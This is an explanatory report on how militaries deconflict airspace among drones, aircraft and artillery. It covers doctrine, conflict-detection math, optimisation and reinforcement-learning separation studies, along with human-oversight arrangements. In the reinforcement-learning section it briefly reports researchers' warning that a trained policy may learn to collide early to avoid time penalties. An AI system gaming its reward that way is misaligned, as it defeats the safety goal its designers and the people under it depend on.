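# Military use of AI to manage airspace, and the role of human oversight

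## How is military airspace shared out, and why do drones strain the method?

Military airspace control means deciding who may use which airspace, at what height and when, so that friendly users do not endanger one another. These users include helicopters, jets and drones. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) also counts artillery shells, rockets and missiles, which cross the same air on the way to their targets. Deconfliction means separating all of these in space or time so that they do not collide.

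Military staffs have long shared out airspace using published schedules, map overlays, radio calls and their own judgement. The number of small drones is now growing faster than those methods can handle. The US Army and others are testing software that finds airspace conflicts and proposes ways to avoid them, and some of that software learns from data.

### Who decides

In a joint operation, several services fight under one commander. That commander holds authority over the airspace and normally delegates it to an airspace control authority, usually the head of the air component. An Army commander therefore has authority over the ground in his area but not the air above it, as Braszko and Marvel (2025) remind Army leaders in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control*, Handbook 25-14 of the Center for Army Lessons Learned.

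The airspace control authority does not command the other services. Under NATO doctrine, it has no authority to approve or refuse another component's operation, and if it cannot agree with a land or naval commander, the joint commander decides.

A division, an Army formation of ten thousand or more soldiers, can ask to control a block of airspace itself. According to *Airspace as a Weapon*, from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the division's commander must justify the need and show that the headquarters has the staff to do it. The block normally reaches up to a "coordinating altitude", above which other controllers take over, and forward to a line on the map some way beyond the front. It is controlled by the Joint Air-Ground Integration Center (JAGIC), where Army specialists in artillery, air defence, aviation and airspace work beside an Air Force team that directs aircraft supporting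 the troops.

Brigades, the level below the division, plan their use of the air and pass requests upward, but they lack the training, people and equipment to control it. When the corps, the headquarters above the division, places its artillery inside the division's area, those guns also need the JAGIC's clearance before they fire.

### What the daily order contains

The airspace control authority writes an airspace control plan, which sets out the standing procedures for the whole operation. The airspace control order then applies the plan to a particular day. It normally runs for 24 hours, alongside the order that assigns aircraft their missions. Staffs begin work on each cycle 72 to 96 hours ahead and issue changes during the day.

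Most of the order consists of coordinating measures. An airspace coordinating measure is a published volume, corridor or height limit that reserves or restricts airspace between a start and an end time. An air corridor is a route of set width and height; pilots stay inside it, and gun crews know not to fire through it without asking. A height block gives one type of user a layer, such as the ground to 300 feet. A restricted operations zone reserves a volume for one activity, such as a drone circling over a crossroads, and other users keep out while it is active. The order also includes measures for artillery and air defence. An aircraft that keeps to its corridor also gives air defenders some evidence that it is friendly.

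A small unit that wants its own volume of airspace fills in a request with the place, dimensions, heights, times and reason, and a plan for what the drone will do if it loses its radio link. The drone's operator sends the request to the battalion, which passes it to the brigade's airspace staff. They enter it in the Army's airspace software and, if the flight needs higher-level approval, send it on to the division.

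### Procedural and positive control

Procedural control separates users by rules and reserved blocks of airspace agreed in advance, so nobody has to watch each aircraft. Under positive control, a controller tracks and directs each aircraft in real time. The controller must be able to locate and identify every user electronically and stay in communication with all of them, much as a civilian air traffic controller does around an airport.

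The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52, Airspace Control* (2021) compares the two methods by the resources they require and the risk they leave. Leaving the air uncontrolled takes few resources but carries the most risk. Standing procedures reduce the risk with modest resources, while full positive control reduces it the most but requires the most radar, radio and staff. The Air Force therefore advises planners to use positive control where the commander can tolerate the least risk or most needs efficiency, and to keep procedures everywhere as a fallback in case the radar or radios fail.

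The JAGIC uses procedural control. Its staff start from the published airspace volumes, but can still give instructions by radio as events unfold.

### One artillery mission

This example is invented and simplified, and real units vary the procedure. An observer sees an enemy mortar and sends its position to the artillery. The artillery staff choose a battery 15 kilometres away and calculate the shell's flight. Without air resistance, and with the gun and target at the same height, a shell that flies for T seconds reaches a height of gT²/8, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A 50-second flight peaks at about 3,060 metres, or 10,000 feet.

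Staff in the JAGIC compare that arc, plus a safety margin, with the airspace volumes active for the next few minutes and with whatever aircraft positions the air defence and Air Force specialists can see. On these figures, the shell is below 1,000 feet only within about 400 metres of the gun or the target, so a helicopter at 200 feet halfway along the line of fire passes safely underneath. The shell crosses the layer between 2,000 and 4,000 feet at roughly 800 to 1,700 metres from either end, so a reconnaissance drone circling at 3,000 feet, about 1.2 kilometres short of the target, would be in conflict with it.

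The cell can have the drone moved, hold the shot until it leaves, or ask another battery to fire from a different direction. To move the drone, the Army airspace staff contact the brigade that flies it. If it were a jet, the Air Force team would call the pilot, because that team exercises the air commander's authority over such aircraft. Every option has a drawback. The drone may be the one watching the target, and a mortar crew can pack up and drive off during a delay. Once the drone has left the shells' path, the cell tells the artillery staff that the air is clear and the battery fires. The clearance depends on the cell's picture of the airspace, so an unannounced launch in the last minute can make it wrong.

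Braszko and Marvel let commanders skip part of this check by deciding which small drones need not keep clear of shells, because in a large battle losing a few drones may matter less than delaying artillery fire.

The cell's equipment adds to the delay. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a press call transcript on the Army programme of that name, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division, said that some members of the JAGIC read radar feeds and others deconflict fires. He said each has "a tool, a box" that connects to another box, often one that only one person knows how to operate. Two of the Army's main tools are the Tactical Airspace Integration System, in which staff enter the reserved volumes, and the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which handles fire missions. Ellis wanted to move all these functions into applications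 that share one body of data, and the Army has since timed how fast such software clears a shot.

Arrangements are looser at lower levels of command. Trainers at the Army's Joint Multinational Readiness Center (JMRC) in Hohenfels, Germany, traced how a brigade's airspace plan reached its users during exercises. It passed through separate command, messaging and map applications. The staff who wrote it were short-handed and, in the trainers' judgement, were the only people in the brigade who understood airspace. Each transfer adds delay and a chance that someone will copy a height or time incorrectly.

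### How the number of checks grows

Twenty years ago the lower levels of the U.S. Army had little in the air. ALSSA, a centre where the American services write common procedures, traces the change to a reorganisation that began in 2004, which gave brigades their own artillery battalions and the Shadow, a drone with a ground crew. Companies received the much smaller Raven. In his foreword to Braszko and Marvel's handbook, Brig. Gen. Cain Baker expects every manoeuvre brigade to use hundreds of drones soon. Trimble reports in *Widespread Drone Ops Drive U.S. Army Airspace Reforms* that the Army plans to field thousands of hand-launched drones.

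The work of keeping airspace users apart grows faster than the number of users. Suppose n users share a block of air and any two might collide. Each can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Twenty users make 190 pairs, 200 make 19,900, and 2,000 make 1,999,000, so ten times the users means about a hundred times the pairs. A person checking one pair a second would need just over three minutes for 20 users, five and a half hours for 200, and 23 days for 2,000.

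Counting every pair of airspace users overstates the work of keeping them apart, because most pairs are nowhere near each other. A controller can rule out a conflict between two drones 30 kilometres apart at a glance, and a computer can sort users by location and compare only neighbours. But drones cluster where the fighting is, and within a cluster the number of pairs to check still rises with the square of the number of drones.

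Reserving volumes of airspace avoids most of the checks. If the 200 users are split into 20 separate zones of ten, each zone has 45 pairs, for a total of 900. Planners also check the zones against each other once, when they write the plan, which adds 190 pairs. The total falls from 19,900 to 1,090. The division does not have to handle the 900 pairs within zones, since the units in each zone can sort out their own flights.

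Reserving a zone wastes airspace when drones use it for only part of the reserved time. At the altitude and in the winds of Fort Carson in Colorado, the medium drones of Ellis's division stayed up for 30 to 40 minutes, according to the U.S. Army transcript. If a unit reserves a zone for two hours and flies one sortie of 40 minutes, the zone is empty for two thirds of the time, while helicopters fly around it and gunners ask permission to fire through it. Smaller zones waste less airspace. Over Iraq and Syria, the U.S. Air Force used "kill boxes", the cells of a shared map grid, and their subdivisions, called keypads, to fit significantly more drones and aircraft into a confined space. This worked because satellite navigation kept each drone accurately inside its cell, but the smaller cells gave staff more boundaries to track and more entries to change whenever the battle moved.

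### Answers that need no AI

In the Army's handbook, Braszko and Marvel prefer procedural control to more tracking for routine drone flights. They consider it particularly important when communications or awareness of the situation are poor. Set heights and boundaries still work after the radios fail, provided that the crews know them and their drones can still hold position. Braszko and Marvel would use positive control for larger drones near airfields and for flights that deliberately work alongside crewed aircraft.

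They suggest that each unit give every class of drone a habitual layer:

| Class of drone | Height above ground | Coordination with the brigade's airspace staff |
|---|---|---|
| Very short range | Treetop level or below | Usually none beforehand |
| Short-range reconnaissance | 300 feet and below | Advisable, though not always mandatory |
| Medium-range reconnaissance | 1,000 feet and below | Mandatory |
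| Long-range reconnaissance | Typically 2,000 to 4,000 feet | Mandatory, ideally with 30 minutes' notice or more |

They also describe a standing restricted operations zone for each battalion. It is active around the clock, has a ceiling of up to 300 feet, and runs from about three kilometres behind the front line to three kilometres beyond the battalion's objective. Most short-range flights can then take place without a separate request. Operators in the two lowest layers must land their drones at once if they notice a helicopter. This rule requires no staff work, but it depends on the operator noticing the helicopter in time.

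The Army's preference for procedural control conflicts with Air Force doctrine. The 2021 edition of that doctrine rated procedural control as less efficient than positive control and effective for low-density airspace, but the air just above a modern battlefield is dense with traffic. (The Air Force has since issued a new edition, which Self (2026) presented in a video, *AFDP 3-52 Highlights*.) The Army's preference still makes sense, because positive control of several hundred small drones would need several hundred reliable tracks and radio links, which an enemy with jammers will attack. The Army therefore accepts a coarser method because it is harder to break. Using layers and zones does not settle whether that method can also handle the traffic.

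Task Force Brawler, a 3rd Combat Aviation Brigade unit in Europe, planned to simplify the method further by assigning low airspace one of three colours (Laga, 2026, *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace*). Green means no helicopters are due, and small drones may fly from the surface to 500 feet. Amber means helicopters are using planned corridors, and the drones keep to either side of them. Red grounds all small drones, and the unit keeps it for emergencies and for helicopters given a new task at short notice.

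The plan is easy to follow. Many drone operators are former infantrymen with no pilot training. They need only hear one word and know the corridors, whereas a full airspace order would require them to read coordinates and times under pressure. A single word also gets through a bad radio link far more easily than a stream of positions. With the colour, one decision for the whole area replaces a separate check of each drone against each helicopter.

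The colour scheme works best where helicopters are few and fly to a schedule. If unplanned flights become common, red will be too, and the brigade loses its reconnaissance whenever red is in force. Drones also still need another way to avoid one another, and the scheme does not deal with shells. Laga writes that a similar scheme "proved effective" with another brigade the year before, but gives no count of near misses, grounded flights or minutes lost, so the claim rests on the judgement of the aviators who devised the plan. They intended to test it at Hohenfels in April 2026, against a strong opposing force and with degraded communications.

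Trainers at Hohenfels have taken a similar approach. The JMRC slides show one large area open to drones by default, with prepared volumes for crewed aircraft that a brigade activates for the shortest possible time. This reverses the older practice, in which drone operators had to request access. France, however, entered a formal reservation to the NATO doctrine over letting drones share the low routes meant for helicopters and other slow aircraft, and warned of a risk to helicopter formations.

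### What units told the Army in 2026

On 10 and 11 February 2026 the Army's aviation branch held a drone summit at Fort Rucker, Alabama, where units reported on a year of flying the new systems. According to *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future* (Hamilton, 2026), airspace management concerned nearly every panel that had used drones. Several groups said that neither the Army nor the civil aviation authority had designed its methods for this much traffic. Chief Warrant Officer Joseph Schwermer of the 25th Infantry Division asked for "a simple permissive airspace structure that we can train with". Panellists from the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions described stopgaps that kept crewed and uncrewed aircraft apart by blocking off areas and fixing routes.

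Lt. Col. Joseph Imbraico, who observes and coaches units at Hohenfels, raised the harder problem of enemy and unidentified drones, whose positions would be unknown even if every friendly drone kept to its zone. Procedural control cannot control them because it works only on users who have read the order. Software also has difficulty with drones that don't report their positions.

The panels mostly proposed simple remedies: training drone and helicopter crews together, and simplifying the rules. Some panellists wanted a new, dedicated airspace management system for both training at home and operations abroad. According to Hamilton, the proposals to use AI concerned a different bottleneck, the passing of target information from the units that spot targets to the units that fire. His article is decent evidence that the problem is widespread, but it summarises opinions from one event and gives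 no rates of collision or delay, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is.

The question of authority is also open. In August 2025 the U.S. Air Force issued an advisory on the airspace below the coordinating altitude. Its announcement, *Air Force Releases Timely Doctrine Advisory on Airspace Control for UAS-Dominated Battlefields* (2025), lists questions that still need answers: how to define that altitude for drones and loitering munitions, what deconfliction systems have to do, and which commanders should hold the authority to prevent friendly aircraft, drones and fires from hitting one another, a question that faster software would not settle.

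### Machine learning and the place of the human

Much of the checking described so far is geometry. A program can compare a shell's arc with a drone's zone using equations that an engineer wrote, without learning from examples. In machine learning, engineers build a model with many adjustable values, and a training procedure changes those values until the model's outputs fit a body of data. The model's behaviour comes from the data rather than from rules that someone wrote. A learned component is a model of this kind used as part of a larger system.

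Ellis's division provided an example from outside airspace control in an exercise at Fort Carson in November 2025. According to the U.S. Army transcript, the division spent about a week training a model to recognise the wrecked vehicles on its firing range as tanks. The model then searched drone video. It passed some detections to a person to decide on. When its confidence was high, it marked the object as a tank, and a person looked at it before the mission continued.

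That arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning nothing happens until a person approves it. In the JAGIC, software might find a safe moment for the shot, but the battery would still wait for an officer to agree. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor intervenes. The software would send the clearance itself, and the officer could cancel it in the seconds before the gun fired. With a human out of the loop, the software would clear the shot and nobody could approve or stop it. One system can combine these arrangements, for instance by rerouting small drones on its own but requiring a person to approve every artillery clearance.

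## What does airspace management software do, and which parts learn?

Airspace management software does the comparing and calculating that staff in a cell such as the JAGIC now do largely by hand. It merges reports into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's identity, position and velocity. It then predicts where each user will be, checks for conflicts, works out changes that would remove them, and ranks those changes for an operator.

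| Step | Inputs | Outputs | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge reports | Radar returns, position reports, airspace orders, fire missions | Tracks, each with an estimate of its error | Physics and statistics; learning to classify objects |
| Predict | Tracks, flight plans, weather, gun data | Each user's path over the next seconds or minutes | Physics; learning for human behaviour |
| Detect conflicts | Predicted paths, required separations | Conflicts, with times and sometimes probabilities | Geometry and probability |
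| Propose changes | Conflicts, closed zones, aircraft limits | New routes, heights or times | Search and optimisation; learning, mostly in research |
| Rank the options | Workable changes, the commander's priorities | A short ordered list | Rules and weighted scores; sometimes learning |

Software can use known equations to calculate the distance between two aircraft or the path of a shell. Machine learning is most useful for questions that no known equation answers, such as what a blurred object is, what a pilot will do next, or which of two drawbacks a commander would rather accept.

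Product descriptions often don't make this difference clear. Ballew (2026), in *When Seconds Count*, describes the US Army's Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS) as performing "physics-based analysis" on live data, which requires no learning. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, describes its ASTARTE programme as automated flightpath planning around missiles, artillery fire and aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* calls the same software "artificial intelligence-enabled", a label that could apply even if only one of the five steps involved learning. In August 2025 the Army asked industry for tools using "machine learning, predictive analytics, and automation" (quoted in CDO Magazine's *US Army Seeks AI Solutions to Manage Crowded Airspace and Enhance Ops*, 2025), of which only machine learning necessarily involves training on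 data.

### Merging reports into tracks

One drone can appear in several feeds at once. Its radio reports its position from satellite navigation, a radar measures its range and direction, and the airspace order lists the zone its unit reserved. The U.S. Army's *Request for Information* offered developers feeds from tactical radars, map data and Blue Force Tracking, the network through which friendly units report their positions.

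The software first determines which reports belong to the same object. It predicts each existing track's current position and assigns a new report to a track if the report is close enough to that prediction. It then combines the prediction with the report, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error. The standard method is the Kalman filter, a set of equations from 1960.

Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is 1,000 metres along a road, with a standard deviation of 30 metres, meaning that about two thirds of such predictions are within 30 metres of the truth. A radar then measures the drone at 1,060 metres, with a standard deviation of 60 metres. The filter weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation, so the prediction counts four times as much as the radar measurement. The combined estimate is 1,012 metres, with a standard deviation of 27 metres, which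 is more precise than either figure alone. The filter repeats this calculation whenever a report arrives, and none of the calculation is learned from training examples.

Identifying an object is harder to express in equations. No engineer can list rules for what an aircraft looks like when it covers a few pixels of hazy sky. In *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft*, Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2022) trained software to find distant aircraft in camera images, with funding from the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Even with training, the task remains hard. Standard detectors perform poorly on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and most shrink large images before processing them, which makes a distant aircraft even smaller.

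A mistake here affects every later step. If a classifier labels a drone as a bird and the software drops the track, the conflict test never runs on that drone.

### Predicting where each user will be

The simplest prediction assumes that an aircraft will keep its present speed and direction. That works for a few seconds, or longer if the aircraft is crossing open country on a fixed course. If the software has the flight plan, it can make a better prediction by including the planned turns.

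Physics is enough to predict the path of a shell. The artillery's computer already calculates that path from the muzzle velocity, the gun's elevation, the wind and the air density in order to aim the gun. A model trained on past shots would have to learn what the equations already provide.

Pilots are less predictable, and training a model on past flights can help. Patrikar and colleagues recorded aircraft tracks and weather at airports, including Pittsburgh-Butler, which has no control tower, and trained a model to predict where aircraft would go next. Pilots approaching a runway fly a customary pattern of turns. A straight-line prediction misses each turn until the aircraft has begun it, whereas a trained model can predict the turn beforehand. Helicopter crews who habitually follow a certain valley would be predictable in the same way. The model's advantage would shrink if the crews changed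 their habits in wartime, because the training data would no longer match how they fly.

Raytheon, which developed ASTARTE, also claims that the system predicts airspace usage, according to Defence Industries' *RTX's Raytheon demonstrates critical software system to improve decision making* (2025). Raytheon's description gives no error rate.

### Testing two paths for a conflict

To test two aircraft, the software works with their relative motion, as if one of them stood still. Let r be the position of the second aircraft minus the position of the first, and v the second's velocity minus the first's. If neither changes course, the second aircraft is at r + vt after t seconds, as seen from the first. The square of the distance between them is

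|r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

where r·v, the dot product, means multiplying the matching components of r and v and adding the results. This is a U-shaped curve in t. Its lowest point is where its slope, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², is zero. Closest approach therefore comes at

t* = −(r·v)/|v|²

and the distance at that moment is |r + vt*|.

If r = (3000, 400) metres and v = (−60, −5) metres per second, the dot product is 3000 × (−60) + 400 × (−5) = −182,000, and |v|² is 60² + 5² = 3,625. So t* is 182,000 / 3,625, or 50.2 seconds. At that time the second aircraft is at about (−12, 149) metres relative to the first, and the two pass about 150 metres apart.

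Whether 150 metres counts as a conflict depends on the separation the commander requires. If every aircraft must have 200 metres clear around it, this pair is in conflict, and the second aircraft enters the protected circle about 2.2 seconds before closest approach, at 48 seconds. If the requirement is 100 metres, there is no conflict.

The software also needs a look-ahead time, because a predicted conflict an hour away is probably not worth acting on. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, used a 50-metre circle and a look-ahead of 15 seconds for small drones. With that look-ahead, the software would not raise an alarm about the pair in the example for another 33 seconds, even with a 200-metre circle.

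A few cases need extra rules. If t* is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart. If v is zero, they stay the same distance apart, and the formula would divide by zero. A complete test also compares heights, since two aircraft whose paths cross on the map may be 2,000 feet apart vertically. If a route has turns, the software splits it into straight legs and tests each one.

The straight-line test misses a conflict that a planned turn will create. Rahman and colleagues suggest running the same test on an aircraft's intended velocity before it turns, which again needs only geometry. *UAS in the Airspace* (Neto, Baum and colleagues, 2022) reviews a geometric method that uses the positions other aircraft broadcast to avoid them. The method's developers tested it on 2,850 scenarios built from traffic recorded in a French terminal control area, the controlled airspace around one or more major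 airports.

### Turning uncertain positions into a probability

Real position reports contain errors, which the calculation above ignores. If the two aircraft's errors are independent, the software can combine them by adding their squares. The 2014 paper *A Complexity Indicator for 4D Flight Trajectories Based on Conflict Probability* assigns the whole combined error to one aircraft and treats the other's position as exact, which simplifies the calculation without changing the result.

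Suppose each aircraft's position error has a standard deviation of s metres in every direction. The error in their relative position then has a standard deviation of about 1.41s. Rahman and colleagues show that only error at right angles to the relative velocity changes the miss distance, since error along it only makes the closest approach earlier or later. The miss distance therefore follows a bell curve centred on 150 metres, and the probability of conflict is the share of the curve within the required separation on either side of zero.

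With a required separation of 100 metres, the example is nominally safe. If s is 12 metres, roughly what a good satellite receiver might achieve, the probability of conflict is about 0.2 per cent. If s is 50 metres, it rises to 24 per cent. If s is 500 metres, it falls to 11 per cent, because the error is now so large that most of the aircraft's possible positions are far apart. A low probability can therefore mean either that accurate tracks show the aircraft missing each other or that the tracks are very poor, so an operator needs to see the size of the error beside the probability.

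An error in velocity causes an error in predicted position that grows with time. A sideways error of one metre per second moves the predicted position by 50 metres after 50 seconds. A longer look-ahead therefore gives earlier but less reliable warnings.

Rahman and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 10,000 random errors for each encounter. When a drone was due to enter the protected circle exactly at the look-ahead limit, a single test detected the conflict less than half the time. The software repeats the test with every new report. Five independent tests, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting the conflict, would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Real tests are less independent because satellite errors tend to persist from one second to the next.

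Their simulated errors may also be too small. They model a standard under which 95 per cent of reported positions are within 30 metres of the truth, but use a standard deviation of 6.1 metres in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, that standard implies 12.3 metres. Real drones that only just meet the standard would probably do worse than the simulated ones.

Weather adds another source of error. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) combines alternative wind forecasts with a trajectory planner to calculate the probability of conflict at successive moments. This proved much more accurate than putting a confidence margin around the predicted separation. Plain simulation is slow for very unlikely conflicts because a one-in-a-million event needs millions of runs to appear. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict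 between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) speeds this up by reaching the rare event through a chain of more common ones. For instance, six stages with a one-in-ten chance each make up a one-in-a-million event. All of these methods use engineered equations or sampling, and none requires a trained policy.

### A shell as a moving object or a reserved volume

The software can apply the same conflict test to artillery. It approximates the shell's curved path as a series of short straight segments and compares each segment with the position of every nearby aircraft when the shell would be there.

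In the fire mission described earlier, a shell flew 15 kilometres in 50 seconds while a drone circled at 3,000 feet, about 1.2 kilometres short of the target. On those figures, the shell descends through the drone's height 46 seconds after firing, at about 360 metres per second. It crosses a circle with a 200-metre radius around the drone in just over a second. If the software treats the shell as a moving object, the drone has to be clear of the shell's path only for that second.

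The alternative is to reserve the whole arc, plus a margin, for as long as the battery might fire. The arc is then empty most of the time, like a drone's reserved zone.

The moving-object method only works if the software has the firing time. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so a gun crew that fires ten seconds late can turn a safe shot into a dangerous one. Reserving a volume allows for such delays. Software could reserve a volume while the mission is in preparation, then switch to the moving-object method once the crew has committed to a time.

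### Proposing a new route, height or time

For a single pair of aircraft, the software can use geometry to find a fix as well as the conflict. In the earlier example, the aircraft would pass 150 metres apart but need to be 200 metres apart. A sideways change in velocity of one metre per second, held for the 50 seconds before closest approach, adds the missing 50 metres. If the change starts only ten seconds before closest approach, it must be five metres per second.

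Rahman and colleagues compared two geometric methods of this kind. One makes the smallest change of velocity that escapes the conflict, and the other pushes the aircraft apart along the line between them at closest approach. They ran each configuration 50,000 times in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, with position updates every second and a fifth of the updates lost. The method that pushed the aircraft apart prevented more intrusions, especially when the aircraft were closing slowly. The smallest-change method leaves an aircraft at the edge of the forbidden region, where a small error can put it back inside.

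Resolving conflicts one pair of aircraft at a time can push an aircraft into the path of a third. To avoid this, software can search for a whole route at once. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), on urban air traffic, names two common methods, A* and Monte Carlo tree search. A* divides the airspace into cells and looks for the chain of cells from start to destination that avoids every closed cell and has the lowest total penalty, such as distance flown. It keeps extending the route with the lowest sum of the penalty so far and an optimistic estimate of the penalty remaining, such as the straight-line distance. If that estimate never exceeds the true penalty, A* returns the route with the lowest penalty on the grid. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible sequences of moves and spends more time on those that turn out well.

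When many users have to change at once, the task becomes an optimisation problem, which means choosing the values that minimise some quantity while obeying a list of constraints. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (Chen, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes a solver that sets departure times for air taxis to minimise their total delay on the ground. No aircraft may leave before its scheduled time, departures from the same site must be a minimum interval apart, and only a fixed number of aircraft may pass each crossing point in any 200 seconds. An airspace cell could choose firing times and drone heights by the same method, with the required separations as constraints.

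The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten users with five possible changes each have nearly ten million joint plans, so solvers rule out whole groups of plans without examining each one. If the problem is small enough, an exact solver can also show that no plan satisfies every constraint. Staff then know they must relax one, for example by accepting a longer delay.

### Ranking the options

Separation rules can eliminate unsafe plans, but they can't rank the safe ones. In the artillery example, suppose moving the drone lets the battery fire in one minute but loses sight of the target for four minutes. Waiting for the drone to leave takes three minutes. Using another battery takes two minutes and leaves the drone in place.

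A simple score adds one point for each minute of delay and a further penalty for each minute without a view of the target. If that penalty is 0.2 points, moving the drone has the lowest score and is the best option: it scores 1.8, while using the other battery scores 2 and waiting scores 3. If the penalty is 0.5 points, moving the drone scores 3 and using the other battery becomes the best option. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how much the view matters.

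Engineers can write that judgement into the software as fixed weights, or commanders can set the weights for each operation. The software could also learn the weights from operators' past choices, but it would then learn their mistakes too.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) favour showing operators the evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They cite a tool in an electricity control room that works this way, and expect the method to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust. It makes sense for planning the next day's airspace, but a cell clearing a shot at a mortar that may soon move has much less time to read the evidence.

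### Reinforcement learning for separation

Reinforcement learning is another way to propose changes. It trains a policy, a function that turns the present situation directly into an action, so the software doesn't have to search for a route each time. Engineers define the state (the set of numbers the policy receives), the actions available to it, and the reward (a score that follows each action).

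Training happens in a simulator, because an untrained policy causes collisions. The simulator generates traffic, the policy chooses actions, and the simulator returns the rewards. The training procedure then raises the probability of actions that led to a higher total reward than expected, and lowers the probability of the others. The four studies below all used versions of proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much one round of training can change the policy.

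Chen and colleagues added a penalty for time in the air to the reward, because if it only penalised close passes, the safest policy would be to slow every aircraft to a crawl. They warn that in very dense traffic, a policy may learn to collide early, which avoids further time penalties.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes an early DARPA-funded system from Boeing and the University of Illinois. Its policy takes eight numbers as input: the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the other aircraft and to the goal. It controls turning and acceleration. The policy trained for 100 million steps, or about three years of flying, in a simplified simulator. Turns in the simulator were gentler than the real aircraft could make, so that the aircraft could follow the resulting routes. Once trained,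 the policy produces a route of 20 waypoints in less than 60 milliseconds.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. Most failures began with the two aircraft already too close. Each simulation included only one other aircraft, which never reacted, and gave the system perfect knowledge of its position. Osipychev and colleagues also demonstrated the system in 2021 on a full-size Cessna 208 Caravan at an airport in Washington state, but left the flight data for a separate paper. They conclude that the system needs an additional safety layer.

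Chen and colleagues' study dealt with many aircraft at once. Each aircraft's state included its own speed, heading and distance to its goal, along with similar data on its neighbours. Each aircraft could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Training took 150,000 simulated episodes and about four hours. At first, two aircraft approaching the same merging point could both decide to give way or both decide to go first. The team fixed this by making each aircraft react only to those ahead of it, which gave the pair a clear order.

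They then asked how many aircraft could pass a crossing point every 200 seconds while keeping estimated collisions below 0.94 per 100,000 flight hours. The answer was seven with the learned policy, four with a simple set of rules, and one with no control in flight. In heavy traffic, aircraft waited on the ground for an average of 158 seconds with the learned policy, 505 with the rules, and 2,566 with no control in flight.

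These figures depend on the limits on departures and on assumptions about collision avoidance. Without the limits, the learned policy was barely better than doing nothing in heavy traffic, with 196 estimated collisions per 100,000 hours against 206. The simple rules were far worse, at 908. The estimates also assume that a separate collision-avoidance system would prevent 99.5 per cent of near collisions, and that few of the rest would end in contact. Under those assumptions, the learned policy met the safety target even though aircraft came within 150 metres of each other about once every four flight hours. An army would probably want a much lower rate before it let the policy direct crewed helicopters.

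Later research has addressed two weaknesses of such policies, which may fail in airspace unlike what they trained on and may meet aircraft that follow other policies. Aziz and Wei (2026) addressed the first in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* by training a policy on routes that crossed at random angles, with varying amounts of traffic. The policy uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to weigh information about any number of nearby aircraft, and changes the aircraft's speed in steps of five knots. They trained it on about 75 simulated days of traffic.

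They tested it on three layouts it had not trained on, with 1,000 episodes for each network. The best version averaged 0.002 near collisions per episode, against 0.027 for an older design. On the two layouts with fixed routes, aircraft spent an average of 30 and 97 seconds per episode closer than the required separation. On random routes, the average was 1,569 seconds, slightly more than with the older design. An aircraft that can only change speed has few ways out of an awkward crossing. The random-route result matters for military use because battlefield traffic often looks more like those routes. Larger versions of the network did not do better overall, and the largest had the most near collisions.

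Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, addressed the second weakness. They simulated two delivery companies, each with ten drones and its own privately trained policy, on crossing routes over a suburb of Dallas. They also tested the learned policies against a stronger set of rules than Chen and colleagues had used, one that accounted for merging traffic and the aircraft behind.

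When one company had faster drones with longer-range sensors, two learned policies averaged 0.22 near collisions per episode, against 0.77 when both companies used the rules. With identical drones, the figures were 0.30 and 0.53. Some of this improvement came from flying more slowly. When the drones were unequal, trips took 23 to 25 per cent longer with the learned policies than under the rules.

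In the unequal case, simulated flights were safest when one company used a learned policy and the other used a set of rules. This combination averaged 0.006 near collisions per episode, and both companies' trips were shorter than when both used learned policies. All these studies assume that aircraft share accurate positions, and none includes artillery or an enemy.

### Why a learned policy is harder to verify

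An engineer can prove that the closest-approach formula gives the right answer for every possible position and velocity, including those nobody has tested, provided that both aircraft hold their course. The proof also makes clear that the answer may be wrong if an aircraft turns.

A learned policy has no comparable proof. The network that Osipychev and colleagues describe has two layers of 256 units, with roughly 68,000 adjustable values, and no single value represents a rule that an engineer could read and check. No one can test every situation either, because even if each of the eight numbers in the state could take only 100 values, there would be 10 quadrillion combinations.

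Testers have to sample encounters instead. If a policy handles 10,000 random encounters without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. To show a failure rate below one in ten million with the same confidence, they would need about 30 million encounters without a failure. The result applies only to encounters like those in the simulator. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy may give wrong instructions when traffic is denser than in its training.

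The policy's actions also change the situations it must handle next. A small error can put an aircraft in a situation that training rarely covered, where the policy's next action may be worse. With several aircraft, each one's response also changes the situation for the others. Sharifi and colleagues suspect that their remaining near collisions happened because one drone's manoeuvre in dense traffic disrupted or delayed the reactions of others.

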